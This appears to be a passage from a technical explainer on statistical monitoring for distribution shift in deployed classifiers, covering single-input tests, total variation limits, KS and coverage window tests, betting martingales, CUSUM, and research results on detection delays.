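A cleverer threshold can't do much about this. Any test on one input comes down to a set *R* of inputs that it rejects. If *P* is the familiar distribution and *Q* the distribution after the shift, the false-alarm rate is *P(R)* and the new rejection rate is *Q(R)*. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between *P* and *Q* on any set, so

*Q(R)* − *P(R)* ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

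When a share β of the inputs comes from a new distribution *V* and the rest from *P*, the left side equals β[*V(R)* − *P(R)*], which is at most β. If 5% of the inputs are anomalies, no test can raise the rejection rate by more than 5 percentage points. The test in the example raises it by 4.3 points, so it has little room to improve.

When every score falls by 0.2, the total variation distance is about 0.08. A test reaches this limit by rejecting every score below −0.1, but it is impractical because it rejects 46% of inputs before the shift and 54% after it. At the 5% level, the left-tailed test is the most powerful test on this score, yet its rejection rate rises by only 2.4 percentage points after the shift.

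Sun and Lampert derive a matching limit on the AUROC, which is the area under the curve of power against false-alarm rate. The curve can never rise above the false-alarm rate plus TV, or above 1. This leaves an unreachable triangle in the corner of the plot with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = (1 + 2TV − TV²)/2.

If the total variation distance between familiar inputs and those from a new source is 0.2, no score computed from a single input can separate the two with an AUROC above 0.68. If 5% of the source's inputs are anomalies and the rest are familiar, the distance is at most 0.05 and the AUROC is at most 0.549.

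### How much real confidence scores overlap

Sun and Lampert measured these quantities on five networks trained on ImageNet, using the confidence of the predicted class as the score. One set of unfamiliar inputs was 7,913 photographs of the ten animal classes that include the bobcats. The other was 3,456 frames from DAVIS, a video collection in which effects such as motion blur are common. The table adds the AUROC limit that follows from each measured distance.

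| Unfamiliar inputs | Network | TV | AUROC limit | AUROC | AUROC with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | MobileNet25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Animals | SqueezeNet | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Animals | ResNet50 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Animals | VGG19 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Animals | NASNetAlarge | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Video frames | MobileNet25 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
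| Video frames | SqueezeNet | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Video frames | ResNet50 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Video frames | VGG19 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Video frames | NASNetAlarge | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The plain score is within about 0.06 of its limit in every row, so the main problem is the overlap between the scores, not the use of a threshold. On ResNet50, a 5% test on this score can reject at most 24% of the unseen animals.

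ODIN added at most 0.07 to the AUROC, even though Sun and Lampert tuned its settings on these same images. On ResNet50 its AUROC for the animals is 0.71, above the plain score's limit of 0.67. This does not contradict the theorem, because the distance in the table is between two sets of plain confidence scores, and the limit applies only to tests on those scores. The photographs themselves may be much farther apart, so another score could separate them better.

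Every test image in these experiments was unfamiliar, as at the end of a gradual shift. Early in the shift, if the unseen animals made up 5% of ResNet50's inputs, the distance would be 5% of 0.19, or about 0.01, so no threshold on its confidence could raise the rejection rate by more than 1 percentage point.

### What stronger scores change

All five networks date from 2019 or earlier, and several newer scores beat plain softmax confidence on the ImageNet benchmark of Dadalto and colleagues. A score that separates anomalies almost perfectly raises the limit for a 5% share from about 1 point to nearly 5 points, and the limit can't go higher. Each alarm is also more credible, because the designer can use a stricter level without missing many anomalies. Someone would still have to count the alarms to learn whether anomalies were becoming more common.

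The improvement may also be smallest when a shift begins. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, graded images from ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the usual ImageNet. They used CLIP features to estimate how far each image's content and style were from those of ImageNet, and divided each scale into eight levels. The lowest content levels include subspecies of familiar animals, and the highest contain clearly unfamiliar objects such as gaskets.

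On ResNet-50, the AUROC of most scores rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest content level to the highest. The nearest-neighbour score gained about 6.6 points per level. These detectors are therefore weakest on the first novel inputs if those inputs come from classes closely related to the known ones. Style had much less effect, and on these images a greater difference in style usually lowered the AUROC slightly. Many scores improved with greater style difference only on generated images with extreme styles, such as papercuts.

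A camera that wears out changes the style of every image while the content stays the same. To imitate an ageing sensor, Sun and Lampert added random noise to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives results for two of their networks, with the noise measured by its standard deviation on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Noise | TV, ResNet50 | AUROC, ResNet50 | TV, NASNetAlarge | AUROC, NASNetAlarge |
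|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The smallest distances may be just estimation error, since flipping the photographs left to right also gave distances of 0.02 or 0.03. NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five networks on clean photographs, and its scores reacted least to the noise. Sun and Lampert caution that stable scores do not mean the labels stay correct, so a more robust network may give less warning.

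Detection does not always improve as the damage gets worse. When Sun and Lampert turned random pixels black or white, the AUROC for NASNetAlarge reached 0.88 with 60% of pixels damaged, then fell to 0.55 at 80%. With every pixel damaged, the network's average confidence was higher than on clean photographs, and it labelled every image "window screen".

### Familiar inputs in the wrong proportions

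A shift can also happen without any unusual input. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only cheap products. The classifier was trained to recognize all of these products, and the only sign of change is that the expensive ones no longer appear.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this with handwritten digits. They trained one network on every digit except 5, then gave it only fives. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.96 and rejected 80% of the fives at the 5% level. They trained a second network on all ten digits and again gave it only fives. ODIN's AUROC was then 0.44, and it rejected 4% of the fives, slightly less than the 5% expected without any shift.

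This failure occurs even though the total variation distance between the full mixture and a stream of fives is large, about 0.9, because fives make up only about a tenth of the familiar digits. A test that rejected every five would have 100% power and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. But it would discard digits that the classifier reads well, and the designer would have to know beforehand which digit would dominate.

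Koch and colleagues conclude that detectors of individual inputs cannot detect such subgroup shifts, and *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) repeats the point. That claim is slightly too strong, because the rejection rate rises if the growing subgroup tends to score low. In the earlier example with a single threshold for day and night photographs, the rejection rate rose from 5% to 11.7% when the share of night photographs went from 10% to 50%. The fives, however, scored slightly higher than the other digits, so the rejection rate gave no useful warning of that shift.

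Some shifts do not change the distribution of scores at all, so collecting more scores does not help detect them. Suppose half of a classifier's familiar inputs are cats and half are dogs, and both animals produce the same distribution of scores. A switch to only cats or only dogs then leaves that distribution unchanged. The same thing happened with Zhang and colleagues' cloud of points, and Jaziri and colleagues extend that result by proving that at least two different out-distributions can produce the same distribution of scores as the familiar inputs.

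A change in the proportions of different groups matters most when the classifier is more accurate on some groups than on others. Suppose a tumour detector is right on 98% of images from most hospitals but on only 80% of images from one hospital, which supplies a tenth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 96.2%. If that hospital comes to supply half of the images, accuracy falls to 89%, even if no single image looks unusual. Koch and colleagues observed lower performance on one hospital's images in a real collection of lymph-node biopsies. A clinic could monitor the proportions directly if it knew which groups mattered, but often nobody has identified or recorded the relevant attribute.

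The frozen camera is an extreme case of the same problem. If it freezes on a randomly chosen familiar picture, the 5% test has a 95% chance of accepting every frame and a 5% chance of rejecting every frame. Averaged over many such faults, the power is 5% and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as with a working camera. The evidence of the fault is that consecutive frames are identical, but the test never compares frames.

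### Each decision starts afresh

The test's decision depends only on the current score and the threshold, so it treats the fiftieth rejection in a row like the first. A thousand scores slightly above the threshold produce no rejections, even if a thousand familiar inputs would normally have produced 50.

A designer could try to make the test so strict that a single rejection serves as an alarm about the source. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100,000 inputs at 5%, the level for each input must be about 0.00005%, which puts the threshold at −4.89 in the bell-curve model. If 5% of inputs are anomalies with scores centred at −3, about one input in 680 scores below this threshold, so the alarm comes fairly soon. But if every score falls by 0.2, the chance of an alarm in 100,000 inputs is only 13%, compared with 5% if nothing has changed.

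Such a strict level is also hard to calibrate, because a conformal p-value can be low enough only with about two million calibration inputs. A single very strange selfie could set off the alarm even if selfies were no more common than before.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) report a similar delay in *OOD-RL-Bench*, using a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained program. They gradually changed how the lander moved, starting at step 166 of 500. The detector that best distinguished drifted steps from familiar ones measured the error in a learned model's predictions of the lander's next state. Its AUROC was 0.869, but it took an average of 326 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334. Its threshold was the most extreme score on held-out familiar data. Many drifted scores were more unusual than the familiar scores from the same step but did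 not cross that threshold until late in the run.

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied simulated robots whose sensor readings became slightly more wrong at each step. The detectors monitored the errors of a model that predicts the next reading, and most combined errors from several steps. They almost never raised an alarm below a certain rate of drift but almost always did slightly above it. A larger prediction model did not change this threshold. Hong's explanation is that a more accurate model reduces both the usual errors and their spread, so the drift stands out no more than before.

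These runs lasted only 700 steps after the drift began, so a slower drift might eventually have triggered an alarm, but the alarm could have come too late. At one rate of drift, a one-legged robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised an alarm. This robot was already unstable and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so the result applies more to fragile systems than to robots in general.

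### How recalibration can hide a drift

Designers often have good reason to update a threshold. For example, longer winter nights may lower the scores of ordinary photographs and cause extra false alarms, and recalibrating on recent inputs brings the alarm rate back to 5%. But recalibrating also brings the alarm rate back to 5% when the change in inputs is harmful.

Suppose every score falls by 0.2 each month, and the designer resets the threshold each month using the previous month's inputs. The test then rejects 7.4% of inputs every month. After 15 months, the scores are centred at −3, as low as the anomalies' scores, but the threshold has fallen to about −4.45. The original threshold would have rejected 91% of these inputs.

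A growing share of anomalies can also contaminate the calibration set. If 5% of the recent inputs are anomalies with scores centred at −3, recalibration lowers the threshold from −1.645 to −2.26, and the power against anomalies drops from 91% to 77%. If 20% are anomalies, the threshold falls to −3.68 and the power to 25%. In both cases the test still rejects 5% of all inputs, because recalibration sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of recent scores.

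Even if the threshold moves, the designer can still track the drift by comparing new scores with the original calibration scores. Dadalto and colleagues use a fixed reference set of 1,000 clean inputs in their experiments on shift. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors search results and recommendations at a large US retailer. It keeps a history of its scores and alert rates and checks separately for abrupt and gradual changes. A history makes a slow decline easier to notice, but if the comparison period moves forward with the calendar, a slow enough decline can still go unnoticed because the baseline declines too. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but it will keep registering changes that the designer has already examined and accepted.

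## Pooling scores over windows and streams

A monitor with a fixed set of reference scores can judge many recent inputs together, so a drift that hardly shows in one score can become obvious. When every score in the bell-curve model falls by 0.2, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a single score is only 0.08. For the average of 215 scores, the distance is 0.86, which barely limits a test's power.

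### Averaging scores or counting rejections

The average of 215 familiar scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√215, or 0.068. The threshold for a left-tailed test at the 5% level is therefore −0.112. After the drift, the average has a mean of −0.2 and falls below the threshold 90% of the time.

A monitor could instead count how many inputs the single-input test rejects. The expected share rises from 5% to 7.4%, and detecting that rise with 90% power takes about 820 inputs, nearly four times as many. Counting discards most of the evidence for a small drift because it treats a score of −1.6 the same as a score of +2, since both pass. Counting the scores below 0 would need only about 340 inputs, although a threshold of 0 would be unsuitable for testing single inputs because it would reject half of the familiar ones.

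Averaging scores isn't always better than counting rejections. Suppose that 5% of the inputs are anomalies with scores centred at −3 and the rest stay the same. Counting then needs about 290 inputs for 90% power, while averaging needs about 450. The change is all in the low tail, where rejections occur, and the average also includes the ordinary variation of the other 95%. A designer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect may want a test that compares the whole distribution of scores.

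### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this with the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To apply it to a window of *m* inputs, the monitor first converts each score to a p-value using the calibration set. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30% of them should be below 0.3, about 60% below 0.6, and so on. The monitor sorts the p-values to find the largest difference between the observed and expected shares, which is the KS statistic.

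Suppose a window of five inputs has p-values 0.04, 0.10, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.60. Four of the five (80%) are at or below 0.35, compared with the expected 35%. This gap of 0.45 is the largest in the window, but it is below the 5% threshold for five inputs, 0.563, so the test raises no alarm.

For larger windows, the threshold is approximately

√(−0.5 ln(α/2)/*m*).

At the 5% level, the threshold is 1.36/√*m* for *m* inputs, or 0.043 for 1,000. The same thresholds work for every continuous score because the p-values of familiar inputs are uniform regardless of the score's distribution.

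With a window of one, the statistic is either the p-value or one minus the p-value, whichever is larger. The exact 5% threshold is 0.975, so the test rejects p-values below 0.025 or above 0.975. This is the two-sided single-input test. (The approximate formula gives 1.36 here, which no gap can reach, so very small windows need the exact values.)

Because the KS test is more general, it can need more inputs than the average does. For the drift of 0.2 it may need several hundred more, though 630 are enough for 90% power. It also assumes that the calibration set is much larger than the window. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a window of 10,000, the threshold is 0.014, and sampling error in the calibration set alone would almost always produce a larger gap, causing a false alarm. The two-sample KS test accounts for sampling error in both sets.

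### What the batch experiments found

Sun and Lampert ran the KS test on the confidence of the predicted class, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the target at batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. A simpler test, which assumed that the average confidence follows a normal distribution, raised too many false alarms on small batches. Another simpler test, which compared how often each label appeared, raised far too many because a batch often had fewer images than ImageNet has classes.

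With batches of 1,000 and a 1% target, the KS test detected essentially every batch of unfamiliar images, including the bobcats and blue whales that the one-sided test on the average had missed. It also detected every frozen camera. Identical frames have identical p-values, so the gap the test measures is at least 0.5. The 1% threshold for 30 frames is 0.29, so the test raises an alarm whichever picture the camera is stuck on. The symmetric test on the average missed about 4% of frozen ImageNet pictures, presumably those with close to average confidence.

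The batch size needed for reliable detection ranged from about 30 for frozen images to between 1,000 and 5,000 for the mixture of ten unfamiliar animals. It varied even more when Sun and Lampert imitated camera faults. The table gives the smallest batch size at which the KS test detected all 10,000 altered batches, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Change to the images | ResNet50 | NASNetAlarge |
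|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 5,000 | not detected at 10,000 |
| Noise, standard deviation 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Noise, standard deviation 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Slight blur | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1% dead pixels | 300 | 5,000 |
| Red and blue swapped | 300 | 3,000 |
| Brightness halved | 3,000 | not detected at 10,000 |
| Left and right swapped | not detected at 10,000 | not detected at 10,000 |

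For most of these faults, NASNetAlarge needed about ten times as many images as ResNet50, because damage changes its scores less. So no single batch size is right for every network and fault, and a designer can't work out the right one without knowing the fault.

### Coverage and short windows

Bar-Shalom and colleagues use ten confidence thresholds at once. Their detector chooses thresholds that should give coverages spread between 10% and 100%, where coverage is the share of inputs whose confidence is above the threshold. It uses familiar data to compute a lower bound on the coverage at each one. In use, it measures the current window's coverage at every threshold and adds up the shortfalls below the bounds. It has to store only the ten thresholds and their bounds, however large the reference set was.

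They compared this with two tests that average a single-input score, either the top softmax probability or entropy. A fourth method ran a KS test on each of the 1,000 class probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for telling shifted windows from familiar ones. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom and adversarial changes. ViT-T is a small vision transformer.

| Method | Window of 10 | Window of 50 | Window of 1,000 |
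|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| KS on class probabilities, ResNet50 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy, ResNet50 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Average top probability, ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Coverage, ViT-T | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Average entropy, ViT-T | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The coverage detector also uses entropy, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.74 at a window of 50 comes from how the two methods pool the same scores. Averaging can miss a shift that coverage detects. On ImageNet-O, whose images ResNet-50 misclassified with high confidence, the average top probability had an AUROC of 0.42 with 1,000 images, while coverage reached 0.99 with only 50. In one such window, coverage was normal at the 90% threshold but well below normal at the 40% threshold. The images lacked very high scores but did not have many very low ones, so the average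 barely changed.

These results don't show two of the detector's weaknesses. It counts only shortfalls, so it would miss a window of overconfident inputs such as the bobcats. Its bounds also describe coverage over the whole distribution, not in a small window. If a threshold has a true coverage of 50%, about 38% of familiar windows of ten contain four or fewer inputs above it. A designer who needs a particular false-alarm rate should check that rate on familiar windows.

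Dadalto and colleagues turn any single-input score into a window test by comparing the window's scores with 1,000 reference scores in a two-sample KS test. (Their printed rule flags windows with a small gap between the two sets of scores, which must be a mistake.) With Fisher's combination of 14 scores on ResNet-50, the test perfectly separated windows of eight OpenImage-O images from windows of familiar images. With three images per window, the AUROC was 0.957, compared with 0.930 for single images. The OpenImage-O windows contained only unfamiliar images, and detection gets harder as familiar ones are mixed in.

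They also imitated a gradual shift, with a stream of ImageNet photographs whose corruption grew more severe in five steps. They averaged the score over a sliding window of 64 images and compared this average with the classifier's accuracy on the same images. For the maximum softmax probability and for Fisher's combination, the correlation averaged 0.96 over 19 kinds of corruption. For the Mahalanobis score it averaged 0.81 and varied a lot. Such a running average is useful to an operator who has no labels. But the damage in this stream only increased, so any score that falls as damage grows would correlate well with accuracy. An operator also can't tell from the correlation how low the average can go before accuracy becomes unacceptable.

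### Betting against the null hypothesis

Repeating a window test brings back the problem of accumulating false alarms. A monitor that runs a 5% test on each of 20 separate windows has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Betting tests avoid this and don't need a window size.

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each input arrives, chooses a number λ between −2 and 2. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ(1/2 − *p*), where *p* is the input's p-value. The bettor gains from low scores if λ is positive and from high scores if λ is negative. If nothing has changed, *p* averages 1/2, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. The table shows the bettor's wealth over five inputs with λ = 1.

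| Input | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.85 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the same five p-values kept repeating, the alarm would come at the 15th input. The single-input test would reject only one input in five.

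Under Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, a bettor who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. To see why, suppose the chance of ever reaching 20 were 6%. A bettor who stopped at 20 would then end up with at least 1.2 on average, but fair bets cannot raise the average above 1. The 5% limit therefore covers the monitor's entire run, so an operator can check the wealth after every input.

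After a drift of 0.2, the p-values average 0.444. The best fixed bet is then λ ≈ 0.67, which takes about 160 inputs to reach 20. A real monitor has to estimate the best λ from earlier p-values, so it takes longer to reach 20.

### Errors in the reference set

The bets are fair only if the p-values are valid. The original versions of this method, conformal test martingales, rank each score among the calibration scores and all the scores seen since. That keeps the p-values valid, but after a shift the new scores contaminate the reference set, as they do with recalibration. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that the contamination is worst when the shift comes early, because the new scores soon make up much of the reference set.

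A fixed calibration set prevents this, but its errors never average out. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the average p-value of familiar inputs typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.009. A bettor who learned the direction of this error could reach a wealth of 20 after roughly 6,000 familiar inputs.

One remedy is to reduce the return on every bet to allow for error in the calibration set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a method by Shaer and colleagues that computes how far the calibration set could plausibly be from the true distribution. The method subtracts an amount proportional to that margin from each bet's return, so the bettor profits only from deviations larger than the margin. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the margin is 0.043. The drift of 0.2 moves the average p-value by 0.056, which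 exceeds the margin by only 0.013, so the wealth takes nearly 3,000 inputs, instead of 160, to reach 20. With 500 calibration inputs the margin is 0.061, and no fixed bet gains on average.

Kuang and Xia work out exactly how p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, so they don't need a margin. With 19 calibration scores, the first familiar input has a 1 in 20 chance of falling below them all. If the first five inputs all do so, the sixth has a 24% chance of doing the same, because the lowest calibration score is probably too high. In general, if *N* of the first *t* − 1 inputs fell in a particular gap between calibration scores, the next one falls in that gap with probability (1 + *N*)/(*n* + *t*), where *n* is the number of calibration inputs. Bets that are fair under these probabilities keep the 5% limit exactly, on average over calibration sets.

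They tested this on small photographs, severely corrupted from the first image on, using the entropy of a classifier's output as the score. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Calibration images | Kuang and Xia | Growing reference set | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

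The advantage is much smaller with a large calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs, the method needed 10% to 23% fewer inputs than that of Shaer and colleagues.

A bet on whether scores are low or high can also miss a shift that changes their spread but not their centre. When Kuang and Xia made the scores 50% more spread out around the same centre, these bets detected almost none of the shifts in 1,000 inputs. A second set of bets, on whether scores are near the middle or in the tails, detected nearly all of them. Splitting the initial wealth between the two kinds of bet covers both cases, and the final wealth is at least half of what the better kind would have reached alone.

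The size of the calibration set limits power no matter how long monitoring continues. Even if an endless stream revealed the new distribution perfectly, the only evidence about the old one would be the *n* calibration inputs. Kuang and Xia prove that if scores follow a bell curve and drift by μ standard deviations, no test that keeps its 5% limit for every possible distribution can have power above Φ(√*n*|μ| − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For the drift of 0.2 and 100 calibration inputs, this ceiling is 64%. It reaches 90% at about 215 calibration inputs, which is also the number of stream inputs the averaging test needs for 90% power when the old distribution is known exactly.

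### Shifts that begin late

Most deployed classifiers run normally for a long time before anything goes wrong. Under the method of Shaer and colleagues, the bettor loses a little money on average with each familiar input and has to win it back after the shift. Liu and colleagues measured the resulting detection delay in simulations where the average score moved by one standard deviation. The median delay was 24 inputs when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 familiar inputs.

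Their solution is to divide the initial wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor holds its share without betting until its starting time, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Its share is small, however, because all the shares must add up to 1. The share for a start at time *t* is roughly proportional to 1/(*t* ln² *t*), and making up for this small share delays the alarm by an amount that grows with the logarithm of *t*. For the drift of 0.2, each doubling of the quiet period adds about 36 inputs to the delay, even without the allowance for calibration error.

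On streams of ImageNet photographs that switched from clean to severely corrupted after 8,000 images, the new method took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for the older one. Liu and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one that knows both distributions.

These are mostly abrupt shifts. The simulations included gradual ones, but in those the average moved by a standard deviation within 20 to 67 inputs, far faster than a lens fogs over. The theory assumes that the distribution stays fixed after the shift, so it doesn't cover a drift that keeps growing. The computation also grows faster than the square of the stream's length, so a monitor that sees 100,000 inputs a day would need a lot of it.

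CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids the dependence on starting time but gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a shift, subtracts a small allowance at each step, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. A long quiet period therefore doesn't leave a negative total that later evidence must offset. But the designer can set only the average time between false alarms, such as one year, and a monitor that runs long enough will certainly raise one. That may be acceptable where alarms are easy to check.

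### What pooling costs

A window of 215 inputs takes about three minutes to fill if 100,000 arrive each day. At a clinic that makes 20 scans a day, the window takes about eleven days to fill, and the classifier keeps making predictions in the meantime.

An alarm about a window also doesn't identify which inputs are out-of-distribution. If 5% of the uploads to the food app are now selfies, discarding the whole window would throw out all the pictures of meals too, so the left-tailed test is still needed to reject individual uploads. Both tests can use the same scores, so running them together takes little extra computation.

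Dependence between inputs is harder to handle. The sample sizes above assume independent inputs, but consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps. The average of 215 scores then varies about as much as the average of 12 independent ones, and the test with a nominal level of 5% raises a false alarm about 35% of the time. Sun and Lampert warn that, for this reason, the usual KS thresholds don't apply to video. Keeping only every hundredth frame would make the scores nearly independent again, but it would also lengthen the delay.

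Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, model the dependence instead. They monitor the errors of a program that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, which can be measured once the vehicles have moved. Even in familiar traffic, these errors alternate between a low and a high mode, and on motorways each mode tends to last for several steps. A detector that treated the steps as independent could raise a false alarm during an ordinary run of high errors. Their detector therefore compares the distribution of pairs of consecutive errors in each block with that in the training data, and adds up the differences as CUSUM does.

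On three driving datasets, the method's AUROC was 0.93, 0.89 and 0.84. The better of two methods that score each moment separately reached 0.74, 0.69 and 0.62, and three simpler versions of CUSUM fell in between. So accumulating evidence over time accounts for a large part of the gain, and modelling the modes adds more. The method needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, which an image classifier rarely gets.

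### Harmful and harmless shifts

A monitor that is better at detecting small changes will also report more harmless ones. With a window of 10,000 and a large enough calibration set, the KS test has 90% power against a drift of only 0.05, which would raise the share of inputs the single-input test rejects from 5% to 5.5%. In the experiments of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, zooming out to 90% lowered ResNet50's accuracy by just 1.8 percentage points, yet the coverage detector identified windows of 1,000 such images perfectly. Sun and Lampert cite research showing that operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the system off, and alarms about harmless changes could well have the same effect.

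Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy. Their method is for prior-fitted networks, models that read a table of labelled examples and then classify new rows without further training. The method briefly retrains the last part of the network to make it contradict its original predictions on the new batch while still classifying a small set of familiar labelled rows correctly.

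If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict, and the error on the labelled rows stays high. The error ends up lower if the new rows lie in a region where the network's predictions are uncertain, because the network can change its predictions there without harming the others. The monitor repeats the procedure on *K* familiar batches and raises an alarm when the error for the new batch falls in the low tail of their errors. This is again a left-tailed test on a sample of one, where the one observation is now a whole batch. Its false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and 99 familiar batches.

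Over 14 datasets, the method did at least as well as 15 others on harmful shifts and raised markedly fewer alarms on harmless ones. But the main comparison may overstate its performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each case using data that included known shifts, which violates the conditions of the false-alarm guarantee. Their proof that the error should fall covers only very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, though direct measurements showed that the conflict between the two aims weakened under shift on nine of the ten.

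The method also has no direct equivalent for most image classifiers. If somebody can label a random sample of recent inputs, they can judge an alarm more simply by estimating the classifier's current accuracy. For a classifier with an accuracy of about 76%, 400 labelled inputs give an estimate to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to tell a serious failure from a harmless change in the scores.
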